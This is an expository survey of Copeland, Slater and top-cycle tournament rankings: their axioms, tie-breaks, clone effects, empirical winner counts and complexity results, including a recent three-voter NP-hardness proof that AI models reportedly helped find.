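The Copeland ranking violates the weak-majority constraint. In the example, it places a, with three wins, above d, with two, although d beats a. Of the ten majority results, the ranking keeps seven, ties two (a with b, and c with d) and reverses one. The transitive closure keeps four, and the Slater order keeps nine.

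The group accepts the reversal in exchange for a ranking that counts every majority win. The ranking also respects unanimity, because an alternative has more wins than any alternative it covers. So b ranks above c, which the weak-majority constraint forbids.

A ranking by wins can reverse far more than one majority in ten. In *Axiomatic and Erdős–Moon approaches to tournament rankings*, Nokhrin and Patrakeev (2025) prove that it always reverses fewer than three quarters of the majorities, and that this bound cannot be lowered. A Slater order never reverses more than half of them.

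To see where three quarters comes from, we can split 2k alternatives into the k with the most wins and the k with the fewest. Each half has k(k − 1)/2 internal contests, and so the same number of internal wins. Since the upper half has at least as many wins in total as the lower half, it must win at least half of the k² contests between them. Even if the ranking reverses every contest within the halves, it reverses at most k(k − 1) + k²/2 of the k(2k − 1) results, which is less than three quarters.

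Nokhrin and Patrakeev approach the bound with a square grid of alternatives with 2k + 1 rows and 2k + 1 columns. Within a column, the alternative in the higher row wins. If two alternatives share neither row nor column, only their rows matter, and each row beats the next k rows above it, wrapping from the top row to the bottom. Contests within a row are cyclic in the same way. The cyclic contests give every alternative the same number of wins, so the few contests within columns determine the Copeland ranking, which puts higher rows first. But the lower row wins about three quarters of the cyclic contests between rows. With k = 10 there are 441 alternatives, and the ranking reverses 67% of the results.

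In that grid, however, all scores lie between 210 and 230 out of a possible 440, which is too close for the order to be taken seriously. When a good ranking exists, counting wins comes reasonably close to it. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved that ordering alternatives by wins reverses at most five times as many majorities as a Slater order, however one breaks the ties. The blog post *Ranking By Wins* (2005) describes their work.

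### Frequent ties

The Copeland rule often returns several winners when there is no Condorcet winner, which is the case it was designed for. With three alternatives and no Condorcet winner, each alternative has one win. With four, there are six contests. If no alternative wins all three of its contests and only one wins two, the total is at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, so at least two alternatives must share first place. A single Copeland winner without a Condorcet winner therefore requires at least five alternatives. Of the 1,024 tournaments on five labelled alternatives, 704 have no Condorcet winner, and the rule picks a single winner in 280 of those, or 40%. Adding voters does not necessarily break these ties, because multiplying every group of voters by a thousand leaves the scores unchanged.

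For large public elections this may hardly matter. Holliday reports that among more than 300 American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates, only two are known to have had no Condorcet winner. A committee that meets a cycle still needs a way to choose, and the obvious tie-breaks disagree even in the example:

- Comparing a and b directly elects a, which beats b.
- The Borda score, which Dasgupta and Maskin use, elects b, with a sum of margins of 6 against 4.
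- The smallest loss, which Holliday recommends, leaves a and b tied, since each has one loss, by one vote. In the electorate of 101 voters above it elects a, whose loss is by 3 votes and not 95.

Holliday argues against starting with a direct comparison of the tied alternatives. If the result between c and d were reversed, a, b and d would have three wins each and form a cycle, so a direct comparison would no longer break the tie. If the committee then turned to the smallest loss within the tied group, and b's loss to a were the narrowest, b would win. Reversing the result between c and d would thus change the winner from a to b. Choosing by smallest loss from the start avoids this.

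In support of that method, Holliday proves that it is the only one satisfying five axioms when there are at most four candidates and no two margins are equal. The plain Copeland rule satisfies four of the axioms, which concern closeness to being a Condorcet winner, irrelevant defeats, strengthened wins, and candidates whose wins another candidate matches or exceeds. It fails the fifth, which requires a single winner whenever all margins differ.

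Ties also mean that changing a single result can greatly affect who wins. *Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (2016) studies sports contests in which two players fix their match. Suppose five players are arranged in a circle and each beats the next two, so that all have two wins and a tie-break, possibly random, selects the champion. Some pair of players then has a combined chance of winning of at most 2/5. If the player who would have won their match loses it on purpose, the other has three wins and is certain to become champion. With n players, no tie-break can guarantee that fixing a match raises a pair's combined chance by less than 1 − 2/(n − 1).

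Under the Copeland rule, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. Voter 3 in the example ranks d a b c e. If she reports a d b c e, a beats d and becomes the Condorcet winner, so the result changes from {a, b} to {a}. She prefers a to b, so this is a successful manipulation in Fishburn's sense. No voter can manipulate the top cycle in this sense.

### Similar alternatives

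Adding a near-copy of an alternative can change the Copeland winners. Suppose every voter ranks a new alternative d′ directly below d. Then b beats both d and d′ and rises to four wins, while a stays at three, so b wins alone. If every voter instead ranks a new alternative a′ directly below a, then a rises to four wins and b stays at three, so a wins alone. In neither case does any voter change their ranking of the original five alternatives. Anyone who can nominate candidates can therefore help a favourite by adding a weaker version of it, or of a rival that it beats.

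The Copeland rule violates Tideman's independence of clones, but it satisfies a separate condition that Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, call immunity to spoilers. If x would win without y, and x beats y, then x or y should win after y enters. The Copeland rule satisfies this condition because x gains a win over y and no earlier rival can gain more than one win, so only y can overtake x. A newcomer can therefore cause an earlier rival to replace x only if the newcomer beats x, as d′ beats a.

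Slater's rule lacks this protection. Adding near-copies of a to the example, all of which a beats, eventually makes d the only Slater winner. Under the Copeland rule, each near-copy gives a another win, and a remains the winner.

### Whom an alternative beats

A win over the weakest alternative counts as much as a win over the strongest. In the example a and b tie, but a beats b, c and e, which have five wins in total, while b beats c, d and e, which have four. It seems natural to give some credit to a for this.

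Nokhrin and Patrakeev show how a group could do so. They prove that every tournament has a ranking with positive scores in which one alternative stands above another exactly when the alternatives it beats have a larger total score. For a, b, c and d, one can find such scores by making each alternative's score proportional to the total score of those it beats among the four. This gives about 1.95 for a, 1.72 for b, 1.40 for d and 1 for c, and a lower score for e. The ties disappear, but the ranking a b d c e now reverses two majorities, d's win over a and c's win over d. The method also violates independence of irrelevant matches, because d's score depends on a's, and therefore on contests that involve neither c nor d.

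*An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (Csató, 2016) shows that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable in general. When some pairs have met several times and others never, no method satisfies both independence of irrelevant matches and *self-consistency*. Self-consistency requires, roughly, that an alternative rank at least as high as another if its results are at least as good against opponents at least as strong. The conflict disappears in a round-robin tournament, where every pair meets once, as in majority voting on all pairs. Every alternative then faces nearly the same opponents, so ranking by number of wins satisfies self-consistency.

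Self-consistency does not put a above b, because although a beats stronger alternatives than b does, it also loses to a weaker one. Its only loss is to d, which has two wins, while b's only loss is to a, which has three. Whenever two alternatives have equal scores, their opponents have the same total number of wins, so the one that beats stronger opponents also loses to weaker ones. It is hard to justify a rule that considers the strength of the opponents an alternative beats but ignores the strength of those it loses to.

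Statisticians have made a similar point with models of competition. In *Ranking in Tournaments and Group Decisionmaking*, published in 1983, Stephen Goddard objected to ranking contestants by victories and proposed to minimize violated results, which is Slater's criterion. A reply of 1985, *Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments*, argued that this criterion falls to Goddard's own objections and described a general class of models that lead back to counting victories. The best-known model of this type, due to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each player x a strength p(x) and assumes that x beats y with probability

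$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+p(y)}.$$

If the matches are independent, the probability of a table of results is a product of such fractions. Each player's strength appears in the numerator once for every win, and the denominators are the same whatever the results. The results therefore affect the probability only through the number of matches each player has won. Reversing a cycle doesn't change the probability, and beating a strong player while losing to a weak one is as good evidence of strength as losing to the strong player and beating the weak one.

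The argument is more convincing for chess than for elections. A chess result is a noisy sign of a player's strength, and it is reasonable to treat separate games as independent. Majority results, however, all come from the same ballots, and the cycle a, b, d arises from three consistent rankings, not from chance. A group that believes its alternatives have an underlying order, which voters perceive imperfectly, can still use the model as a rough guide. If the voters want different things, the scores have no underlying strength to estimate, and the case for the rule rests on Rubinstein's axioms.

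## Where the three rules agree and differ

In the running example, the three rules choose different winners, and the rankings behind them treat the ten majority results differently.

| Rule | Winners | Ranking | Results kept | Results turned into ties | Results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | a, b, c, d | {a, b, c, d}, {e} | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Copeland | a, b | {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} | 7 | 2 | 1 |
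| Slater | a | a b c d e | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The Slater winner here is also a Copeland winner, and both Copeland winners belong to the top cycle. In every case, Copeland and Slater winners belong to the top cycle, but a Slater winner need not be a Copeland winner.

Copeland winners belong to the top cycle because its members have more wins than any outsider. If k alternatives lie outside the top cycle, each member beats all k of them, while an outsider can beat at most the k − 1 other outsiders. Slater winners belong to the top cycle because every Slater order is a majority chain, and the top cycle contains the first alternative in every such chain.

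### Two majority wins are enough

A member of the top cycle may need a long path of majority wins to reach another alternative. Copeland and Slater winners never need more than two. The reason is that no alternative covers them, where x covers y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers, and **an alternative is uncovered exactly when it reaches every other one in at most two majority wins.**

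For the proof, suppose x loses to y. If x beats some z that beats y, then x reaches y in two wins, and y does not cover x because y loses to z. If there is no such z, then y beats everything that x beats, so y covers x.

Copeland and Slater winners are always uncovered. An alternative that covered a Copeland winner would have more wins, and one that covered a Slater winner would rank above it in every Slater order. In the example, a reaches d in two steps through b, b reaches a through d, and d reaches b and c through a, so all three are uncovered. Alternative c is covered by b, and its only path to b is c, d, a, b, which takes three wins.

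All three voters rank b above c. The Copeland rule and Slater's rule exclude c, but the top cycle includes it. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein report a theorem in *Tournament Solutions* that explains the difference. It covers rules that treat alternatives alike and depend only on which alternatives beat which. Such a rule never chooses an alternative that all voters rank below some other alternative if and only if it always chooses from the uncovered set.

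The limit of two wins also matters when voters and alternatives have positions in a space, such as addresses in a town, and each voter prefers nearer alternatives. Suppose x beats y and the distance between them is D. Each voter who prefers x is at least D/2 away from y. More than half of the n voters prefer x, so the total distance from the voters to y is at least nD/4. Choosing x instead of y adds at most D for each of the other voters, which is less than nD/2 in total. The total distance to x is therefore at most three times the total distance to y.

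Applying this argument twice gives a factor of 9 for an alternative that needs two wins. Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Improved Metric Distortion for Deterministic Social Choice Rules*, describe a finer argument that lowers the factor to 5. The total distance to any Copeland or Slater winner is therefore at most five times the smallest possible total. No deterministic rule based on the voters' rankings can guarantee a factor below 3. For a member of the top cycle that needs k wins, repeating the simple argument gives only a factor of 3^k.

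In large random tournaments, almost every alternative can reach every other in at most two wins. Suksompong (2024), in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice*, gives a short proof. If a coin toss decides every pair, the chance that x beats a given z and z beats y is 1/4. With m alternatives, the chance that no such z connects x to y is (3/4)^(m−2), which falls much faster than the number of pairs grows. With 50 alternatives, the chance that even one is covered is about 0.1%.

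Saile and Suksompong extend the result to pairs with unequal chances. The uncovered set almost certainly contains all m alternatives if the weaker side's chance of winning shrinks more slowly than √(log m / m). The corresponding threshold for the top cycle is 1/m, so the uncovered set is more selective when upsets are rare. The Copeland rule is unlikely to select every alternative even when a coin toss decides each pair.

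### When the three rules agree

If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the top cycle. Copeland and Slater winners belong to the top cycle, so all three rules select the Condorcet winner alone. Without a Condorcet winner, the top cycle has at least three members, so the three rules cannot all select the same single winner. They can still agree on several winners, as in a cycle of three alternatives, where each rule selects all three.

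The three rules can elect the same winner and still rank the other alternatives differently. If every voter in the example placed a new alternative f above the other five, all three rules would elect f but would still rank a, b, c, d and e in three different ways.

The three rules give the same full ranking exactly when the majority relation is transitive. In that case the transitive closure equals the majority relation, and a Slater order reverses none of its pairs, so both give the same ranking. The m alternatives have m − 1, m − 2, …, 0 wins from top to bottom, so the Copeland rule gives that ranking too. If the majority relation has a cycle, the transitive closure contains a tie and a Slater order does not, so these two rankings differ.

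Even with cycles, the rankings agree about alternatives on different levels of the closure. An alternative on a higher level beats everything on all lower levels, so it has more wins than any alternative there, and every Slater order ranks it above them. The Copeland ranking, the Slater orders and the closure therefore differ only in how they arrange alternatives within a level.

### No common winner

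Slater's rule and the Copeland rule can choose different winners from the same top cycle. Suppose three voters rank six alternatives as follows:

- voter 1: A B C D E F
- voter 2: B C D E F A
- voter 3: E F A B C D

In each comparison, the alphabetically earlier alternative wins, except that E and F beat A. B has four wins, A and C have three, D and E have two, and F has one, so B is the only Copeland winner.

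The ranking A B C D E F reverses two majorities. No ranking reverses fewer, because the cycles A, B, E and A, C, F have no result in common. Putting B on top reverses at least three, since it reverses A's win over B and at least one result in each of the cycles A, C, E and A, D, F. Putting C on top also reverses at least three, namely its two losses and at least one result in the cycle A, B, E. D, E and F each have at least three losses, all of which are reversed when that alternative is on top. So A is the only Slater winner, and the Slater and Copeland rules have no winner in common.

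Alternative A has one more loss than B, but every cycle includes A, so once A is ranked first, the other five alternatives can be ordered without further reversals.

Brandt, Dau and Seedig (2015), in *Bounds on the disparity and separation of tournament solutions*, study the smallest tournaments in which two rules give different results and the smallest in which they share no winner. For the Copeland rule and Slater's rule, the first has four alternatives and the second has six. The two rules give different results on the alternatives a, b, c and d of the running example.

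With five alternatives, the Slater and Copeland rules always have a common winner. Both elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, so suppose there is none. If the highest score is three wins, a Copeland winner has one loss. Ranking the other four alternatives requires at most one reversal, so some ranking puts the Copeland winner on top with at most two reversals. Every alternative that is not a Copeland winner has at least two losses, so putting it on top requires at least two reversals. If the highest score is two wins, all five alternatives have two wins and all are Copeland winners. The same argument works for four alternatives.

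Adding a third rule can produce three groups of winners with no overlap. The *Banks set*, introduced by Jeffrey Banks in 1985, contains the possible winners when a committee votes between two alternatives, then between the winner and the next alternative, and so on, with voters who look ahead and vote strategically. If the voters are sincere, the possible winners under such agendas form the top cycle. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (Brandt and Grundbacher, 2023) lists the known sizes at which the Banks set shares no winner with the other two rules.

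| Rules with no common winner | Smallest known example | What else is known |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and Copeland | 13 alternatives | No smaller example exists |
| Banks and Slater | 14 alternatives | Every example has at least 11 |
| Banks, Slater and Copeland, all disjoint from one another | 139 alternatives | |

All these winners still belong to the uncovered set, and so to the top cycle.

### How far apart the rankings can be

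Charon and Hudry (2011), in *Maximum Distance Between Slater Orders and Copeland Orders of Tournaments*, measure how much the full rankings can differ. They compare strict orders, so ties in the Copeland ranking can be broken in any way. The distance between two orders is the number of pairs they rank in opposite ways, out of n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n alternatives.

| Tournaments considered | Largest distance, n odd | Largest distance, n even | n = 11 (55 pairs) | n = 12 (66 pairs) |
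|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | n(n − 1)/2 | (n² − 3n + 2)/2 | 55 | 55 |
| The top cycle contains every alternative | n(n − 1)/2 | (n² − 3n − 2)/2, for n of at least 8 | 55 | 53 |
| There is only one Slater order | (n² − 5n + 6)/2 | (n² − 5n + 8)/2 | 36 | 46 |

With an odd number n of alternatives, a Copeland order can be the exact reverse of a Slater order, but this depends on ties. If the alternatives are arranged in a circle and each beats the next (n − 1)/2, all have the same number of wins. Every strict order is then a Copeland order, including the reverse of any Slater order.

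The two rankings can also differ widely on pairs that the Copeland ranking does not tie. In the grid of 441 alternatives that Nokhrin and Patrakeev use, the Copeland ranking reverses 67% of the majorities. Turning that ranking upside down would reverse at most 33%, and a Slater order reverses as few majorities as possible, so it also reverses at most 33%. The Slater order therefore agrees with the majority and disagrees with the Copeland ranking on at least 34% of all pairs, although the Copeland scores in that grid are all close together.

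### Contests among similar alternatives

The two rules also differ in whether contests among similar alternatives can affect the others. Suppose R beats X, Y and Z, each of these beats S, and S beats R, so that X, Y and Z have the same results against R and S. If X beats Y and Z, X and R tie under the Copeland rule with three wins each. If X, Y and Z form a cycle instead, each has two wins and R wins alone with three. So whether the Copeland winners include X, Y or Z depends on contests that do not involve R or S.

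Slater's rule elects R in both cases, because reversing S's win over R changes only one result, while reversing either R's wins over the similar alternatives or their wins over S changes three. The top cycle contains all five alternatives in both cases. Under both rules, the contests among similar alternatives do not affect whether an outsider wins or whether at least one of the similar alternatives wins.

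This property matters for committees that decide by a series of majority votes. Hervé Moulin proved in 1986 that a rule must have the property if its winners are exactly the possible results of such a procedure with strategic voters, as Brandt and colleagues explain in their chapter on tournaments. The Copeland rule lacks the property, so no such procedure can implement it. Sean Horan proved in 2013 that suitable procedures exist for both Slater's rule and the top cycle, but his proof does not construct the one for Slater's rule.

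Horan showed that one procedure can guarantee a winner with at least two thirds of the highest Copeland score. Felix Fischer and colleagues had already shown that, with many alternatives, no procedure can guarantee much more than three quarters of that score.

### The cost of a tie

One number is enough to describe the difference between Slater's rule and the transitive closure. Charge a ranking 1 for every reversal and p for every tie, and look for the weak order with the lowest total:

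$$\text{cost} = \text{reversals} + p \cdot \text{ties}.$$

In the example, the transitive closure has a total penalty of 6p, the Slater order has 1, and the Copeland ranking has 1 + 2p. A ranking that reverses no majority has at least six ties, and every other ranking has a penalty of at least 1. The closure is therefore the best ranking if p is below 1/6, the Slater order a b c d e is the best if p is above 1/6, and the two are equally good at 1/6. The choice between them depends on whether the group considers one reversed majority worse than six ties.

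For a cycle of three alternatives, a complete tie has a penalty of 3p and the best strict orders have a penalty of 1, so the complete tie is better when p is below 1/3. This threshold falls as the cycle grows. Suppose the majority relation on m alternatives is transitive except that the bottom alternative beats the top one. The best strict order then reverses one majority preference, while a complete tie ties all m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the threshold is 2/(m(m − 1)), or 1/45 for ten alternatives.

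**If p is at least 1/2, the rankings with the lowest penalty are exactly the Slater orders.** Suppose a ranking has a level with t tied pairs, which add pt to its penalty. Any strict order of that level and its reverse have t reversals between them, so one of the two has at most t/2. Swapping two neighbours changes the number of reversals by one, so the orders cannot all have exactly t/2, and some order must have fewer. Breaking the ties in that order lowers the penalty, because pt is at least t/2. The best ranking must therefore be strict, and the penalty of a strict ranking is its number of reversals.

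When p is positive but small enough, the transitive closure is always the only best ranking. Suppose the closure has T tied pairs. If p is less than 1/T, its total penalty is less than 1, which is lower than that of any ranking with a reversal. Every other ranking without reversals has more ties, so its penalty is higher too.

For values of p in between, the best ranking may contain both ties and reversals. Suppose three alternatives form a cycle, and each beats all four members of a copy of a, b, c and d. If p is between 1/6 and 1/3, the best ranking ties the three alternatives at the top and puts the other four in a strict order with one reversal. Neither the top cycle nor Slater's rule gives this ranking. It may suit a group that accepts small ties but not large ones.

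The Copeland rule does not correspond to any value of p, and in the example its ranking always costs more than the Slater order.

Published measures of distance between rankings also penalize ties. Kemeny's 1959 distance counts a tie against a strict preference as half a reversal, which corresponds to p = 1/2. Ronald Fagin and colleagues studied other values in 2004. Values below 1/2 do not give a proper distance, because going from "x above y" to "y above x" by way of a tie would have a total penalty of 2p, less than the penalty of 1 for the direct change. This is a drawback for measuring how far apart two rankings are, but a group that only wants to weigh ties against reversals can still choose a smaller p.

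### How many winners each rule leaves

In *Maps of Tournaments*, Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa (2026) counted the winners under all three rules in 368 real and artificial tournaments with 12 players each.

| Source | Tournaments |
|---|---|
| Structurally different tournaments from a graph generator | 100 |
| Twelve randomly chosen teams from an NBA basketball season | 80 |
| Twelve randomly chosen teams from a Polish bridge league | 68 |
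| Models in which stronger players are more likely to win | 60 |
| A coin toss for every pair | 20 |
| A strict ranking with random upsets | 20 |
| A strict ranking, a circular tournament and combinations of the two | 20 |

The basketball data cover the 20 regular seasons from 2000/01 to 2019/20. Each pair of teams met two to four times a season, so Nikolow and colleagues counted the team with more total points as the winner.

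The Copeland rule gave a single winner in 224 of the 368 tournaments (61%) and Slater's rule in 236 (64%). Each rule gave a single winner in some tournaments where the other did not. The top cycle had one member in only 46 tournaments (12.5%) and contained all 12 players in 268 (73%). In the remaining 54, it excluded some players but still contained several.

The top cycle has one member exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, so all three rules must agree in the 46 tournaments with a Condorcet winner. In the other 322, Slater's rule picked a single winner only slightly more often (190, or 59%) than the Copeland rule, which simply counts wins (178, or 55%).

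These percentages depend on the mix of tournaments, which Nikolow and colleagues chose for variety. The NBA tournaments were fairly close to a strict ranking, and the size of the top cycle varied most among these and similar tournaments. The bridge tournaments were much further from a strict ranking, perhaps because bridge teams play for total points and sometimes risk losing a match to gain a large bonus.

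None of the 368 tournaments comes from an election. Nikolow and colleagues separately derived tournaments from artificial elections with 8 candidates and 96 voters, and most of these tournaments were close to a strict ranking. Even random ballots produce more order than coin tosses, because each ballot is itself a consistent ranking. If a majority of three random voters ranks a above c, the chance that a majority also ranks a above b is 63%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. Committees can therefore expect small top cycles more often than the figures for the 368 tournaments suggest.

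## Computing the rules, and how few voters make it hard

A computer can quickly find the winners under all three rules for 12 players, as in the maps of tournaments. As the number of alternatives grows, the Copeland rule and the top cycle stay easy to compute, but no known method finds Slater orders quickly in every case.

All three rules start from the majority relation. With n voters and m alternatives, computing it means checking n ballots for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. For a thousand voters and 100 alternatives, that is about five million checks, which take a computer very little time.

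### Counting wins and finding the top cycle

Computing the Copeland rule takes one pass through the pairs, adding 1 to the winner's score for each pair, so the running time grows with m².

The transitive closure ranks groups of alternatives that can all reach one another. Graph theorists call these groups strongly connected components, and Robert Tarjan published a method in 1972 that finds them in time proportional to the number of majority results. In a tournament, the win counts alone are enough. Any k alternatives have k(k − 1)/2 wins among themselves and at most k(m − k) wins over the others. They reach this maximum exactly when they form a dominant set. Members of a dominant set also have more wins than outsiders, so one can sort the alternatives by wins and compare each running total with

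$$\frac{k(k-1)}{2} + k(m-k).$$

| k | First k alternatives | Their total wins | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | a, b | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | a, b, c | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | a, b, c, d, e | 10 | 10 |

The two numbers are first equal at k = 4, so the top cycle is {a, b, c, d}. Each later k at which they are equal marks the end of another level, which here is {e}.

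A majority chain is also easy to find, because Rédei's insertion method compares each pair at most once. Slater orders are hard to find because they must have the fewest reversals.

### Searching for a Slater order

Five alternatives have 120 strict rankings, ten have 3.6 million, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. There is a better method than trying them all. Once some alternatives occupy the top places, the best order for the rest depends only on which ones remain. If f(S) is the fewest reversals in any ranking of a set S, then

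$$f(S) = \min_{x \in S} \bigl(\text{number of members of } S \text{ that beat } x + f(S \setminus \{x\})\bigr).$$

A computer can work out f for all sets, starting with the smallest. In the example, the last step compares the sums 1, 2, 3, 2 and 5, which are the Slater scores of a, b, c, d and e. With 20 alternatives, there are about a million sets and ten million sums to compute, and with 30 there are about a billion sets and 16 billion sums. Each further alternative more than doubles the work.

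### NP-hardness and parallel questions

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check efficiently. One such question is whether a tournament has a ranking with at most k reversals, since the ranking itself is the proof.

A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP itself. Many problems in scheduling, logic and network design are NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has an efficient method. The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to give a *reduction*, an efficient translation of a known NP-hard problem into the new one.

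Whether x is a Slater winner is a different kind of question, because a ranking with x on top does not prove that x wins. Some other ranking might have fewer reversals. An *NP oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any NP question at once. We could ask it whether the example has a ranking with at most 0, 1, 2, … reversals, and whether it has such a ranking with b on top. The smallest number that gets a "yes" is 1 for the first list of questions and 2 for the second, so b is not a Slater winner. No question depends on the answer to another, so we can ask them all in parallel.

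The class of problems that an efficient method can solve with one such batch of questions is called Θ₂ᵖ, or parallel access to NP. It contains NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger. One could also find the smallest number of reversals by asking questions one at a time and halving the range with each answer. For 50 alternatives, which form 1,225 pairs, this takes at most 11 questions.

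### From general tournaments to seven voters

Finding the fewest results to remove so that no cycle remains was long known to be NP-hard for directed graphs in general, which can leave many pairs unconnected. Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked in 1992 whether the problem is still hard for tournaments, where every pair has a result. Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it is, by removing the randomness from an earlier reduction by Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman. Conitzer found a more direct proof the same year, and Pierre Charbit, Stéphan Thomassé and Anders Yeo published a third in 2007.

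Conitzer's reduction starts from the problem of finding how many clauses of a logical formula can be true at once. Six groups of similar alternatives represent each variable, and a single alternative represents each clause. The order of a variable's six groups in a ranking determines whether the variable is true or false, and a clause alternative causes fewer reversals if the clause is true.

These proofs show that finding a Slater order is NP-hard. Olivier Hudry had shown that deciding whether x is a Slater winner is in Θ₂ᵖ, and Michael Lampis's *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* shows that this problem is as hard as any in that class. Lampis modified Conitzer's reduction so that Slater orders correspond to solutions of the formula with as many true variables as possible. He added two alternatives to one of the six groups for each variable, so that an order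 making the variable true disagrees with slightly fewer majorities than one making it false. For the variable being asked about he added three, so that it is true whenever it is true in at least one of the best solutions.

By McGarvey's theorem, majority voting can produce every tournament used in these proofs, but the number of voters may have to grow with the number of alternatives. Some applications have few voters and many alternatives. For example, when a search service combines the results of a few search engines, the engines are the voters and the web pages are the alternatives. A fixed number of voters cannot produce every tournament, so the problem might be easier when there are few voters.

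In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for four voters, and for any larger even number. Bachmeier and colleagues give a short version of the argument. They start with any directed graph and put a new alternative z in the middle of each arrow from x to y, so that x beats z and z beats y. This does not change the number of arrows one must remove to break all cycles, because removing either half of an arrow has the same effect as removing the whole. Two voters can produce all the first halves and two more all the second halves, with every other pair tied. The method needs those ties, so it does not work for an odd number of voters.

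For odd numbers, researchers instead looked for small electorates that produce the tournaments in Conitzer's proof. Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues produced them with nine voters in *It Only Takes a Few* (2013). Peters needed only seven in *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (2016), as did Bachmeier and colleagues, a group that included Peters.

The seven voters are a single voter and three pairs. The single voter's ranking already gives most of the required results. The voters in each pair agree on some chosen comparisons and disagree on all others, so they shift the chosen margins by 2 and do not change the others. McGarvey's construction uses a separate pair of voters for every result, but here one pair corrects many results at once. Every margin in the final profile is 1, so the proof covers both Kemeny's and Slater's rules. Lampis showed that his own stronger result also holds for seven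 voters.

### Three voters

Dwork and colleagues had asked about three voters in 2001, and the question stayed open for 25 years. In July 2026 Madarasi and, independently, Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard in this case too. Both use profiles in which every pair splits 2 to 1. Kemeny's and Slater's rules agree on such profiles, so the proofs cover both: **finding a Slater order is NP-hard even when three voters split every pair 2 to 1.**

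The problem is hard with three voters, and it stays hard with any larger odd number because adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin. With one voter, the majority relation is simply that voter's ranking, so no computation is needed.

| Source | Odd numbers of voters for which Slater orders are hard |
|---|---|
| Proofs of 2006 and 2007 | No fixed number |
| Brandt and colleagues | 9 or more |
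| Bachmeier and colleagues | 7 or more |
| Madarasi; Peters | 3 or more |

Madarasi also proved that deciding whether x is a Slater winner is Θ₂ᵖ-hard even with three voters. Lampis had proved this for seven.

OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction in Peters's paper. Peters had been asking language models for some time to settle the case of five voters. He gave this model the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and warned it not to try to produce Conitzer's tournaments with five voters, which he considered a dead end. After working on its own for about six hours and 45 minutes, it found a new, complicated reduction that used 26 groups where Conitzer had used six.

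Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then made little progress on the three-voter case but left notes and scripts. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra used these to find a reduction for three voters in about four hours. Peters and the models simplified it until it again needed only six groups, and the proof checker Lean has verified a formal version. Peters wrote the paper himself because he found current models very bad at explaining their thinking to humans.

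### The reduction from maximum cut

Both three-voter proofs start from the *maximum cut* problem, which is to divide the points of a network into a left side and a right side so that as many edges as possible run between the sides. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges can do so. Deciding whether at least k edges can run between the sides is NP-complete.

In Peters's version, six groups of similar alternatives, A to F, represent each point. Each group has M members, where M is very large. The alphabetically earlier group wins, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. The cycles A, B, D and B, C, E and C, D, F have no result in common, so every ranking reverses at least three of the results between groups. Only two orders reverse exactly three:

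- A B C D E F, which puts the point on the left
- D A E B F C, which puts the point on the right

Two further alternatives, ℓ and r, represent each edge. Peters sets their majority results so that each fits best among the groups of one of the edge's endpoints. For instance, at the endpoint numbered first, ℓ loses to A and beats the other five groups. If that endpoint is on the left, ℓ fits directly below A without reversing any results there. If the endpoint is on the right, D stands above A, so every position for ℓ reverses its results with at least one whole group.

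The results at the other endpoint are similar. In total, ℓ saves M reversals if at least one endpoint is on the left, and r saves M if at least one is on the right. An edge within one side therefore saves M reversals, and an edge between the sides saves 2M.

A reversal between two groups adds M² to the total number of reversed results, which is more than the edge alternatives could make up for, so a Slater order must use one of the two orders for every point. There are fewer than M results among the edge alternatives, so they cannot outweigh a single additional edge between the sides. A Slater order therefore gives the best division of the network, and an efficient method for finding Slater orders would solve maximum cut.

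Three voters can produce this tournament. Within each point, they rank the groups A E F B C D, B D F A C E and C D E A B F, which decides all 15 comparisons between groups by 2 to 1, as required. Voters 1 and 3 list the points in numerical order, and voter 2 lists them in reverse. Voter 1 places ℓ and r among the groups of the edge's first endpoint, voter 3 among those of its second endpoint, and voter 2 among those of a point halfway between. At the first endpoint, voters 2 and 3 disagree on every comparison with ℓ or r, so voter 1 decides the results. At the second, voters 1 and 2 disagree on all of these comparisons, so voter 3 decides.

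Madarasi's reduction follows a similar plan, but it uses one alternative for each edge and starts from networks in which every point has four edges. The smallest such network has five points, and the reduction turns it into an electorate with 61,460 alternatives. The theorem concerns how the work grows as alternatives are added, so a committee of three with ten candidates can still find its Slater orders almost instantly.

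### Majorities of more than two thirds

The problem is easy if every majority contains more than two thirds of the voters. Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Each voter can agree with at most two of these results, so q voters supply at most 2q votes for them in total. Three majorities of more than two thirds would require more than 2q votes, so they cannot form a three-cycle. The majority relation is therefore transitive, and all three rules return the same ranking, which one can find by counting wins.

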